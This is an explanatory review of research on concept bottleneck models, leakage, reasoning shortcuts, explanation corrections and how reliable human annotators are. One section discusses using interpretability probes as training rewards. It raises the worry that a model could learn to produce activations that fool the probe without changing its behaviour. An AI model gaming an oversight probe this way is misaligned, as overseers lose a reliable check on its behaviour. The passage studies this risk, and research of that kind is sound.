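| Concepts from a sparse autoencoder, labelled by GPT-4.1 | Machine labels for about 1,000 images per concept | About 40 requests per concept | More accurate than earlier bottlenecks with the same number of concepts per decision | No, a model provides the concept labels |
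| AnyBottle | Machine-proposed names for a few dozen concepts | No human concept labels, but a person should check the names | About a tenth as many concepts as earlier methods without annotation | No |

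## Does the model learn the concept the person meant?

Human supervision is worth the effort only if the model learns the concept people had in mind. High concept accuracy doesn't guarantee this, because a unit named "hooked beak" can match the labels on every test image and still carry information about something else, or respond to the wrong part of the bird.

### How a score of 0.6 can mean "hawk"

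Suppose a bottleneck model has to tell cormorants, which are waterbirds, from hawks, which are landbirds, and its only concept is "hooked beak". Both birds have hooked beaks, so the concept can't separate them. But joint training also lowers the task loss, so the model learns to give cormorants a score of 0.7 and hawks a score of 0.6. The final layer multiplies the score by 40 and subtracts 26 (the numbers are invented):

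| Bird | Score for "hooked beak" | Total | Probability of "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cormorant | 0.7 | 2 | 88% |
| Hawk | 0.6 | −2 | 12% |
| Hawk, after a person confirms the hooked beak | 1 | 14 | Over 99.9% |

Both scores are above 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. The difference between them is leakage, because it identifies the bird but has nothing to do with the beak. When a person corrects the model by truthfully confirming that the hawk has a hooked beak, this leakage causes the model to predict with near certainty that the hawk is a waterbird.

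### The experiments that exposed leakage

One way to detect leakage is to give a model too few concepts and see whether it does better than those concepts allow. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained models on the knee X-rays with only one of the ten concepts at a time. A predictor given the concept's true value had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 in the severity grade. The jointly trained models, which had to predict the concept from the image, had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. The single number meant to represent one sign of arthritis must therefore have encoded much of what the model had learned about the knee.

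Models whose two parts were trained separately had errors of 0.56 to 0.79, much closer to what one concept can support. But separate training doesn't always prevent leakage, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Their model had to classify digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true concept values were always "no" and gave no help. Without leakage, the model should have scored 50%, but it scored 69%.

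The extra accuracy came from small differences between the scores. A score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, so a 9 might get 0.02 and a 0 might get 0.0001. The scores roughly preserved the order of the images along the direction in which the images varied most, and position along that direction is enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy.

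In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments, the label was whether at least two of three hidden numbers were positive, and the model had concepts for only two of the numbers. Someone who knows only the signs of those two numbers has to guess when the signs differ, which limits the AUC to 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two scores must also have encoded the third number's sign.

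### Remedies for leakage

The simplest remedy is to round each concept score to yes or no before the final layer sees it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts revealed nothing about the label. Graded scores still gave high accuracy, while yes-or-no values brought it down to about 50%, as they should. Rounding isn't a complete solution, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about the data. Rounding can also greatly reduce accuracy when the concept list is incomplete, as it did on PartImageNet, where accuracy was about 10%.

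Adding an unnamed unit for the missing information didn't reliably work in the experiment with three numbers. The unit often failed to match the missing concept, and the named units still leaked. Making the internal variables uncorrelated also failed in a test on digits, because uncorrelated variables can still carry information about each other.

A more direct approach is to penalise the extra information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) adds a loss term that pushes each part of the bottleneck to keep only what is relevant to its own concept. In Alshami and colleagues' comparison of six designs, this one had the highest species accuracy on the birds, at 74%, but its concept accuracy was 72%, compared with 95% or 96% for the other five.

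*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against trying to remove all leakage. If the concept list is incomplete, a model needs information beyond it to be accurate. The paper calls leakage benign when it supplies this information but stays separate from the part of the representation that a correction changes. To encourage benign leakage, the paper adds a loss that measures the model's task error after a program sets every concept to its true value.

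He tested a model with 22 bird concepts and 500 unnamed numbers against a bottleneck whose parts trained separately:

| Measure | With 500 unnamed numbers and the added loss | Separately trained bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Average concept AUC | 0.937 | 0.939 |
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |

The model with unnamed numbers also responded well to corrections. About 4.3 of the model's five largest weights for each species were on the same concepts as in the separately trained bottleneck. The overlap was about 4.5 between two separately trained bottlenecks with different random seeds, and 2.0 without the added loss.

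This is good evidence that a leaky model can still use its named concepts. But a person can't tell what information the 500 unnamed numbers encode, and it could include the water behind the bird. This is the main problem for anyone who collects concept labels to prevent such shortcuts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help a model exploit them, but sets the problem aside because it affects neural networks in general.

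### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much more a predicted concept reveals about the task label than the true concept does:

leakage of concept *i* = max[0, (*I*(*ĉᵢ*; *y*) − *I*(*cᵢ*; *y*)) / *H*(*y*)].

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount of information one variable provides about another, and *H*(*y*) is the total uncertainty about the label. If cormorants and hawks are equally common, *H*(*y*) is 1 bit. The true value of "hooked beak" provides 0 bits about the species, while a score of 0.6 or 0.7 provides 1 bit, so the leakage is 1, the maximum.

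Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models that looked equally good on standard tests. In one pair, trained on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, both models scored 100% on the concepts and on the task. When all the predicted concepts were replaced with true ones, one model stayed accurate, but the other's accuracy fell to 67 percentage points below what the true concepts could support. The two differed only in the weight on the concept loss, which was 0.1 in the first and 0.01 in the second. Raising this weight generally reduced leakage, but never to zero, and a weight above about 10 often made the model learn the task poorly.

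A low leakage score can mislead too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage scores of 0.098 for a concept embedding model, 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.002 for a design that predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. The last score is low because the information bypasses the concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead checks for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image, so high accuracy after retraining points to leakage. A label-free bottleneck leaked strongly in the paper's tests.

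Graded scores aren't the only source of the extra information. Saralajew and colleagues trained bird models on concept labels alone and restricted how much of the image each concept score could depend on. They then tested how well a probe could identify the species from the scores:

| Image area behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
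| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Most of the species information therefore seems to come from outside the small patch that shows the concept, although the networks in the table may differ in other ways.

Even a small patch can come from the wrong part of the bird. In the 33-pixel model, the patch with the highest score for a body concept was near the body only 18% of the time, because the model often used the head instead. This happened because the majority vote gives every crow the same labels, so a crow's head predicts the colour of its belly. Training on the original labels for each photograph raised the figure to 46%.

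### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Leakage adds information to a concept, but a model can also swap the meanings of its concepts and still get every answer right. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call this a reasoning shortcut. They studied neuro-symbolic models, in which a network predicts concepts and fixed rules turn these into an answer, and usually only the answers have labels.

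In one example, a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that marks every pedestrian as a red light always stops when it should, so no number of labels showing whether to stop would reveal the mistake. If an ambulance reused the network with a new rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency, it would then drive on when a pedestrian was in the road.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives a small example with handwritten digits. The network reads each digit separately, and a rule adds them up. The two training examples are a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5. A network that reads these digits correctly gets both sums right, but so does one that reads the 2 as 4, the 3 as 1, the 4 as 3 and the 5 as 6.

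We can count the possible readings. There are six ways to make 5 from two digits and ten ways to make 9, so 60 sets of readings fit the data and 59 of them are wrong. Extra supervision helps by ruling some out:

| Supervision | Sets of readings that fit |
|---|---|
| The two sums | 60 |
| The sums, and a label saying which digit is the 2 | 10 |
| The sums, and a further sum, 2 + 4 = 6 | 6 |
| The sums, and the products of the same pairs (20 and 6) | 4 |
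| The sums, the further sum and a label for the 2 | 1 |
| The sums, and labels for the 2 and the 4 | 1 |

The additional sum helps because it links the two pairs. Otherwise, the network can misread one pair without affecting the other. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) identifies such disconnected rules as one cause of shortcuts and symmetrical rules as another. Adding more copies of the original two sums would not rule out any shortcuts.

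Marconato and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. When three kinds of neuro-symbolic model learned to add pairs of digits, their F1 for recognising the digits was 0%. When they learned to both add and multiply the same pairs, F1 rose to between 98.3% and 99.8%. In another task, the models had to predict whether an odd number of three concepts were true. All of them learned a shortcut, even though the training set contained every combination of the concepts. Making the network predict each concept separately removed the problem there.

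But separate prediction isn't always enough. In another experiment, the training pairs never mixed odd and even digits. One kind of model had an F1 of 99.3% for the sums and 0.2% for the digits. Labeling some of the digits raised its digit F1 to only 21.5% and hardly helped the other two kinds of model. Combining these labels with a loss that encourages the network to use all the digits equally often brought the digit F1 of the three kinds to 41.5%, 88.0% and 98.6%.

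Real driving scenes were harder. A model with 21 concepts, trained with labels only for the actions, reached an F1 of 71.4% on the actions and 39.4% on the concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept F1 to 60.5% but lowered the action F1 to 68.2%.

In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to models that also learn the final step. These models have even more ways to reach the right answers, so bottleneck models with few concept labels are at risk. The breast-mass models that diagnosed well but barely recognised the radiologists' concepts may be an example.

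### Does a corrected explanation mean corrected reliance?

When a birdwatcher objects that a model relied on the water in a photo to identify a bird, training on that feedback may reduce the reliance or only change the model's explanation. To tell which happened, researchers have to remove or change the water and see whether the model's answers change.

Corrections made the digit network and the hyperspectral plant network much more accurate on images where the grey squares or the background no longer indicated the answer, so both networks relied less on those shortcuts. The study of gender classification had no such test, so we don't know whether the model's reliance on its shortcut changed along with the maps.

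A good-looking map is weak evidence partly because many maps show only the effect of small changes. Suppose a model contains a unit σ(20(*w* − 0.5)), where *w* is the amount of water in the picture. At *w* = 1, the unit's output is almost 1 and its gradient is only 0.0009, so a gradient map would show almost nothing over the water, even though removing the water would change the output to almost 0. The map is also no longer an independent measure of whether a gradient penalty worked, because the penalty directly rewards low values on the map.

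Maps also depend on the method that produces them. Alshami and colleagues measured what share of each map fell on the relevant body part in bird photographs. For the same concept embedding model, the share was 40% with Grad-CAM, 68% with Guided Grad-CAM and 29% with a simpler gradient method. Of the models compared, the one with the lowest share under Grad-CAM tied for the highest under the simpler method. Margeloiu and colleagues found that maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, but they suspected the mapping methods might be unsuited to bottleneck models.

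Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of a bird that a concept refers to, to test whether the model relied on it. In a concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's probability by only 0.034 on average, hardly more than blurring a random area did, but it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The model relied on that body part to identify the species, but the concept scores that a person would inspect barely reflected this reliance.

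### Using a model's internals as a reward

In the experiments so far, people or programs used a model's internals to understand it or correct it. Developers can also use them to calculate the reward in reinforcement learning. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this at Goodfire to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact. Checking such statements normally takes a person or a large model with web search. Their method uses the activations of the model itself, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters:

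1. Gemma answers questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, picks out the factual claims and checks them on the web.
2. Two probes learn from the results, one to find claims and one to estimate how likely each is to be false. They read the activations of the original Gemma.
3. During training, Gemma gets each suspicious claim back and decides whether to keep, retract or correct it.
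4. Other probes estimate how well the retraction or correction deals with the mistake. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the text. The original model also judges whether the response is readable and on topic, and the program multiplies the scores to get the reward.
5. Reinforcement learning changes the weights of the trained Gemma but not those of the frozen copy.

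The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. It generated 32 possible responses to each suspicious claim and used the probes to pick one. The reduction had three sources:

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims to begin with | 10 points |
| Inserting the corrections into an answer made the rest of it more accurate | 35 points |
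| Corrections and retractions dealt with the false claims themselves | 13 points |

Only the first 10 points come from the trained model alone. The rest requires running the probes whenever someone uses the model. The original, untrained Gemma also improved by roughly 30% when it ran with the same probes and inserted its own corrections. Even in the full system, the probes caught only 56% of the false claims, and the model handled 42% of the ones they caught badly.

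The reward cost about $3,818 for the first 300 training steps. The researchers estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064. Gemma made about as many claims per answer after training (63.4) as before (63.6), so it didn't reduce its errors by saying less. Its scores on standard benchmarks also changed little.

People chose the goal and wrote the instructions, but Gemini labelled the individual claims, so the probes learned what Gemini counts as a false claim. Gemini also graded the final results with the same tools. Prasad and colleagues checked many of its judgements by hand, which reduces but doesn't remove the concern that Gemini's idea of a false claim differs from what people meant.

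### Can a tool used in training still serve as a check?

Many researchers object to using a probe's score as a training reward. A probe that detects bad behaviour is useful partly because the model wasn't trained to satisfy it. If the probe supplies the reward, the model may learn to produce activations that score well without changing its behaviour. The problem would then remain, and the probe would no longer detect it. Goodfire accepts that simple versions of the method fail in this way.

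Goodfire's main safeguard is to run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the model, so the trained model can change the activations that determine its reward only by writing different text. Prasad and colleagues then tested the probes on the trained model's own activations and found that the probes identified successful corrections about as well as on the frozen copy. This is encouraging, but it covers one behaviour, one model and a fairly short training run, and the researchers say that more training might change the result.

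The objection also applies to interpretability as a whole. Some researchers hope to keep it out of training so it can serve as a final test. Goodfire suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. This works only if the two sets make different mistakes. For example, two probes trained on Gemini's labels could both miss a false claim that Gemini had labeled true. A test that doesn't read activations, such as having people check the claims, would be more independent.

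Others defend basing rewards on a model's internal states, but think that success depends on the design. They point out that people feel compassion when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see it. Human motivation therefore seems to respond to internal beliefs, and compassion usually lasts. This suggests that a reward based on internal states can be stable, but it doesn't show how to build one. Critics reply that nobody can yet interpret everything inside a large network, so training pressure may shift to the parts that people don't understand.

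### Which tests would show that a model learned the concept?

Concept accuracy on held-out examples is the natural starting point, but the labels have to describe each example, and the majority-vote labels for the birds don't. A better test would use labels for individual photographs and include birds that differ from the majority label for their species, such as a black tern with white underparts.

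Interventions test whether the model's answer depends on the concept in the right way. Researchers can fill in the true concept values and compare the model's accuracy with that of a predictor trained on true values. They can also hide a bird's beak in a photograph and check that the score for "hooked beak" falls. Parisini and colleagues warn that although a poor response to true values reveals leakage, a good response doesn't rule it out, especially in concept embedding models.

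Data shift tests whether a model still recognizes a concept when the features that usually appear with it change. Alshami and colleagues tested six models on computer-generated birds in which one attribute of a species had been replaced by another. Five of the six had concept accuracies of 95% or 96% on ordinary bird photographs. On the altered birds, the six models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of the images, which is worse than chance, and correctly marked the old one as absent in 50% to 61%.

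## How reliable are people as a source of feature feedback?

Most experiments on concept interventions and explanation corrections use simulated users, which answer instantly and never contradict the stored labels. Papers often still call this human intervention. In the main "human intervention" test in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a program raised the score of every concept marked present in the stored labels. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) simulates a person by weakening the concepts behind each wrong prediction, although a real user wouldn't know which predictions were wrong.

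Simulated corrections can show whether a model responds properly to a correct answer, but they don't reliably show how much accuracy would improve with real users, who may miss mistakes or introduce new ones.

### How people use concept interventions

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave a concept bottleneck model to 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten photographs as either melanoma or a harmless growth, and could adjust the model's concept values with sliders. Seven participants made a total of 93 adjustments, but only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. The concept values generally became more accurate or stayed about as accurate, while the model's diagnoses mostly didn't improve. The model seems to have weighed the concepts differently from the doctors.

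Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, with 705 people, in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, and another told two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. The table shows how often people were right with different kinds of help.

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
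|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and six concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Letting people change the concepts added at most one point to the benefit of showing them. More than a third of the people who had this option never used it. Overall, people changed 22% of the wrong concept values and 9% of the correct ones for emails, and 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the correct ones for sparrows.

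Those small percentages matter because most concept values are correct. Suppose a sparrow model gets 10 of 100 values wrong. At the measured rates, people would fix about three of these and introduce errors in four or five of the other 90, making the concepts slightly less accurate. This calculation could be too pessimistic, because people may have made some of the changes to see how the model reacted.

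People who did use the option on the sparrows reached 86% accuracy. They may have been more motivated, although the same selection made no difference for emails. Bogani and colleagues think that interventions help most when the task is hard but the concepts are easy to see. They chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand.

### Training on wrong concept labels

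Annotators' mistakes can also affect a model during training. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) measured this in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* by adding errors to the bird labels and to the labels in AwA2, a set of animal photographs. They flipped each yes-or-no concept label with a fixed probability and replaced class labels with random other classes at the same rate. Wrong concept labels alone did almost as much damage as wrong concept and class labels together.

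| Share of labels changed | Concept accuracy, birds | Species accuracy, birds | Species accuracy after correcting every concept | Concept accuracy, animals | Class accuracy, animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% | 75.3% | 41.9% |

With 112 concepts, a concept accuracy of 85.4% means about 16 wrong values per bird, compared with four for the model trained on clean labels. Correcting all of them afterwards doesn't fully repair the model, because its final layer has also learned from bad data. A model trained with 40% noise was less accurate, even when given every true concept value, than the clean model with no corrections.

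The noise harmed some concepts much more than others. About 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average. With 20% noise, the model's accuracy was 66.5% on these concepts and 99.0% on the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction all belonged to this 23%.

Park and colleagues suggest that the vulnerable concepts may be ambiguous or rare in the dataset. Rarity seems the more likely cause, since every label had the same chance of being flipped. Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs show a hooked beak. Flipping 20% of the labels leaves 40 of those 50 correctly labelled, but it also wrongly labels 190 of the other photographs "hooked beak", so only 17% of the photographs with that label show one.

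The proposed remedy has two parts. The first is sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights *w* where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly:

min over *w* of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of loss(*w* + ε) ],

where ε is a small change to the weights and ρ limits its size. The second part is to correct the concepts that the trained model is least certain about. The table shows species accuracy on the birds before and after ten corrections per image.

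| Training method | Concepts corrected | With 20% noise | With 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 50.3% → 62.1% | 4.0% → 6.3% |
| Ordinary | Most uncertain | 50.3% → 82.0% | 4.0% → 10.7% |
| Sharpness-aware | Random | 54.2% → 65.6% | 5.0% → 7.1% |
| Sharpness-aware | Most uncertain | 54.2% → 85.1% | 5.0% → 12.4% |

The remedy works well at 20% noise and hardly at all at 40%. Most of the recovery comes from choosing the right concepts to correct, and a program supplied those corrections without error. When the researchers supplied wrong values instead, a few did little harm to the model trained on clean labels, but models trained on noisy labels quickly became worse. The new training method added 3.9 points before any corrections at 20% noise and 4.7 points with clean labels, so it seems to be more a general improvement than a way to handle noise.

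Random flips also reduce accuracy more than real disagreement does. The original bird labels differ from the voted ones in about 18% of cases. When Saralajew and colleagues trained on the original labels, species accuracy fell by 14 points, compared with 24 points when 20% of labels were flipped at random. The two studies used different networks, which could account for some of the gap. But people's labels often differ from the vote because of something in the photograph, such as a hidden wing, and a network can learn to predict those differences.

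### When people aren't sure

Most concept bottleneck models are built for yes-or-no answers, but someone looking at a cormorant's half-hidden foot might prefer to answer "probably". That word has to be converted to a number, and the number used can change the prediction. In the earlier example, entering 1 for webbed feet gave "waterbird" a probability of 83%. Entering 0.9 gives 77%, and entering 0.6 gives 50%.

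Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, found this problem in the original bird dataset, whose annotators had marked their answers "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Changing the number assigned to "probably" sometimes dramatically changed how much corrections helped. A single mark also doesn't show what the person was unsure about. Someone may be certain that a beak isn't rounded but unable to decide between two pointed shapes.

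The researchers therefore asked 89 people for more detail. Each person annotated two photographs for all 28 groups of concepts. For each group, they selected the options they considered possible and dragged bars to show how likely each was. This produced 4,984 answers, which the researchers call CUB-S.

People's uncertainty was concentrated on a few options and varied from person to person, whereas the researchers' earlier simulations had made every concept equally uncertain. People tended to give probabilities too low for unlikely options and too high for likely ones, and they favoured answers of 0 and 100. Most people's probabilities were fairly accurate overall, partly because they correctly gave zero to rare colours such as purple, but a few people's were very inaccurate. The researchers judged accuracy against the typical appearance of each bird species, so some apparent errors may have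 been correct descriptions of an unusual bird.

Models trained on definite labels performed badly when given uncertain answers, even in the simulations. Training on uncertain labels helped in the simulations, including when the amount of uncertainty in training didn't match the user's, but too much uncertainty in training made the models worse. With the real answers from CUB-S, models trained on the older "probably" labels recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and some human answers still changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

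### Do people understand the explanation they are correcting?

People can't sensibly object to what a model relied on unless they understand the explanation of its decision. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate an explanation has to be before people can predict what a model will do. The study showed 200 people jagged lines, which a simulated classifier sorted by whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a dip. The lines had many similar bumps, so people needed a heat map to find the one that determined the class.

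The researchers shifted the heat map so that it covered all or only part of the right stretch. Participants practised on 20 lines and learned the classifier's answer after each one, then predicted its answers for 20 more. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the classifier used.

| Share of the heat map in the right place | Correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
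|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, but at 70% the explanations had lost most of their value, and nobody in the last two groups predicted more than 75% of the answers correctly. Even with perfect heat maps, some people did little better than guessing, while others did very well. People's ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the heat maps were fully correct, so asking users whether an explanation makes sense may not reveal a bad one.

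The task deliberately gave people only the heat map to judge by. A birdwatcher looking at a heat map of a bird photo, by contrast, already knows that highlighted water isn't part of the bird. The results are therefore more relevant to data such as sensor readings, where people have less prior knowledge to use.

### Does the order of the examples matter?

Someone who sees a model fail ten times in a row may become suspicious of everything it does next. Earlier research found such order effects, but in a task where people couldn't correct the system. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) looked for them with 713 participants in a task closer to explanatory interactive learning. Participants saw blurred photographs of faces, each with a box that supposedly showed what a classifier had relied on, and had six seconds to confirm the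 box or move it onto the face.

In the first experiment, 60% of the 40 boxes were in the right place. One group saw most of the errors early, another saw most of them late, and a third saw them evenly spread. After people confirmed or moved the boxes, the boxes covered about 76% of the face in all three groups. Order had its clearest effect on difficult images with a wrong box. There, the final boxes of people who saw most of the errors early had a 19% overlap with the wrong box, compared with 24% in the other groups, so they followed the model slightly less.

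The second experiment had two sessions, and participants believed that the model had been updated in between. The boxes were right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time in the first session, depending on the group, and 60% of the time for everyone in the second. In the second session, all three groups covered 78% of the face on average and agreed with the model about equally often. The groups differed slightly in how well they handled right and wrong boxes, but the researchers say this may be noise.

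Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects don't seriously threaten this way of correcting models, and the evidence supports that for simple visual corrections. Difficulty mattered far more than order. In the first experiment, people covered 88% of the face in easy images and 62% in difficult ones. The researchers haven't tested concept corrections or sequences that move from easy examples to hard ones.

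### Whose concept does the model learn?

When annotators disagree, some may be wrong, or they may mean different things by the same word. Suppose six of ten people call a bird's belly red and four call it reddish-brown, so a majority vote records "red". The vote removes noise if a different four disagree each time, but if the same four always draw the line between the colours in a different place, it removes their version of the concept.

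*Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) describes a growing body of research that treats disagreement among annotators as information. Annotators can disagree because of carelessness, ambiguity or missing information, but also because they interpret the material differently. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group's view before combining the views. Someone still has to decide which group's concept a system should use.

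Voting on the bird labels can hide a lot of disagreement between annotators. Saralajew and colleagues found that removing the labels annotators were unsure about barely improved agreement between the original and voted labels, which stayed between 82% and 84%. This suggests that most of the mismatches were not guesses. Disagreement also limits how well a model can match odd-one-out judgements, and people in the Steerling study gave each other's concept names only middling ratings.

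Experts can agree much more closely. For the skin-disease photographs in *SkinCon* (2023), independent dermatologists agreed with the concept labels 94% of the time. High agreement is easier to reach when most concepts are absent from most images, and 26 of the 48 concepts appear in at most 50 of the 3,230 photographs in the larger part of the dataset.

A high average can also hide worse labels for one group of patients. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) examines how these concept labels relate to skin tone. Only 424 of the 3,230 photographs show dark skin. In a hypothetical case where agreement was 80% on those and 96% on the rest, the average would still be about 94%. A model trained on such labels could learn the concept less reliably for people with dark skin while its overall concept accuracy remained high.

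Masks raise the same problem, because people have to agree on where something begins and ends. *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (2025) compares outlines of skin lesions drawn by different annotators, using an overlap score from 0 to 1. Of 2,394 images, 818 scored above 0.90, but 23 scored 0, meaning the outlines didn't overlap at all. A penalty on everything outside one annotator's outline could teach the model to ignore what another considers the lesion.

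Whether a project needs experts depends on what it asks people to judge. In *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* (2023), three people without medical training helped check skin-image datasets. They were about as good as experts at spotting irrelevant images in two of the three datasets, but experts were better at finding wrong diagnoses. Similarly, a layperson may recognize that a ruler in the picture is irrelevant to the diagnosis without being able to label the lesion's texture.

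### Does giving feedback change people's trust?

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that people trusted a system less when they could correct it. Their 153 participants reviewed 90 photographs in which a simulated system had drawn boxes around faces. Some participants fixed the boxes and believed that the system was learning from them, while others only said whether the boxes were right. Everyone saw 18 errors, but the system's accuracy rose for some participants, fell for others and stayed the same for the rest.

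People who fixed the boxes rated the system as less accurate and trusted it less, even when the system improved. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember a mistake they fixed more easily than a correct answer that needed no work.

The same researchers' 2026 follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, tested the effect of fixing boxes separately from the effect of believing that the system was learning. That belief made no significant difference. According to the abstract, fixing boxes lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but neither effect was statistically significant in the expanded experiment. People who fixed boxes did think that the system had become worse over time. The 107 participants included some from the 2020 study, so this was only partly a new test.

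Two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a classifier that sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks. Some participants edited the list of words the classifier had relied on, while others gave simpler feedback or none. The type of feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. The researchers think this is because choosing relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so it feels less like fixing obvious errors. But the experiments also replaced pictures with text and changed the feedback task, so they can't show that this was the cause.

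Bogani and colleagues found no overall difference in trust between people who could change concepts and people who couldn't, but those who did change some were less inclined to agree that the system could outperform a human novice. Lower trust can be appropriate if it comes from noticing real errors. In Furby and colleagues' dermatology study, participants agreed with the model's original diagnosis 66% of the time on photographs where they adjusted concepts, close to its accuracy of 70%, and 82% of the time where they left the concepts alone. However, they may have adjusted concepts mainly where they already doubted the diagnosis.

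People can also believe a model is improving when it isn't. In both textbook experiments, participants thought the classifier was becoming more accurate from round to round, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. In a feedback loop, this could lead someone to stop correcting a model that hasn't improved.
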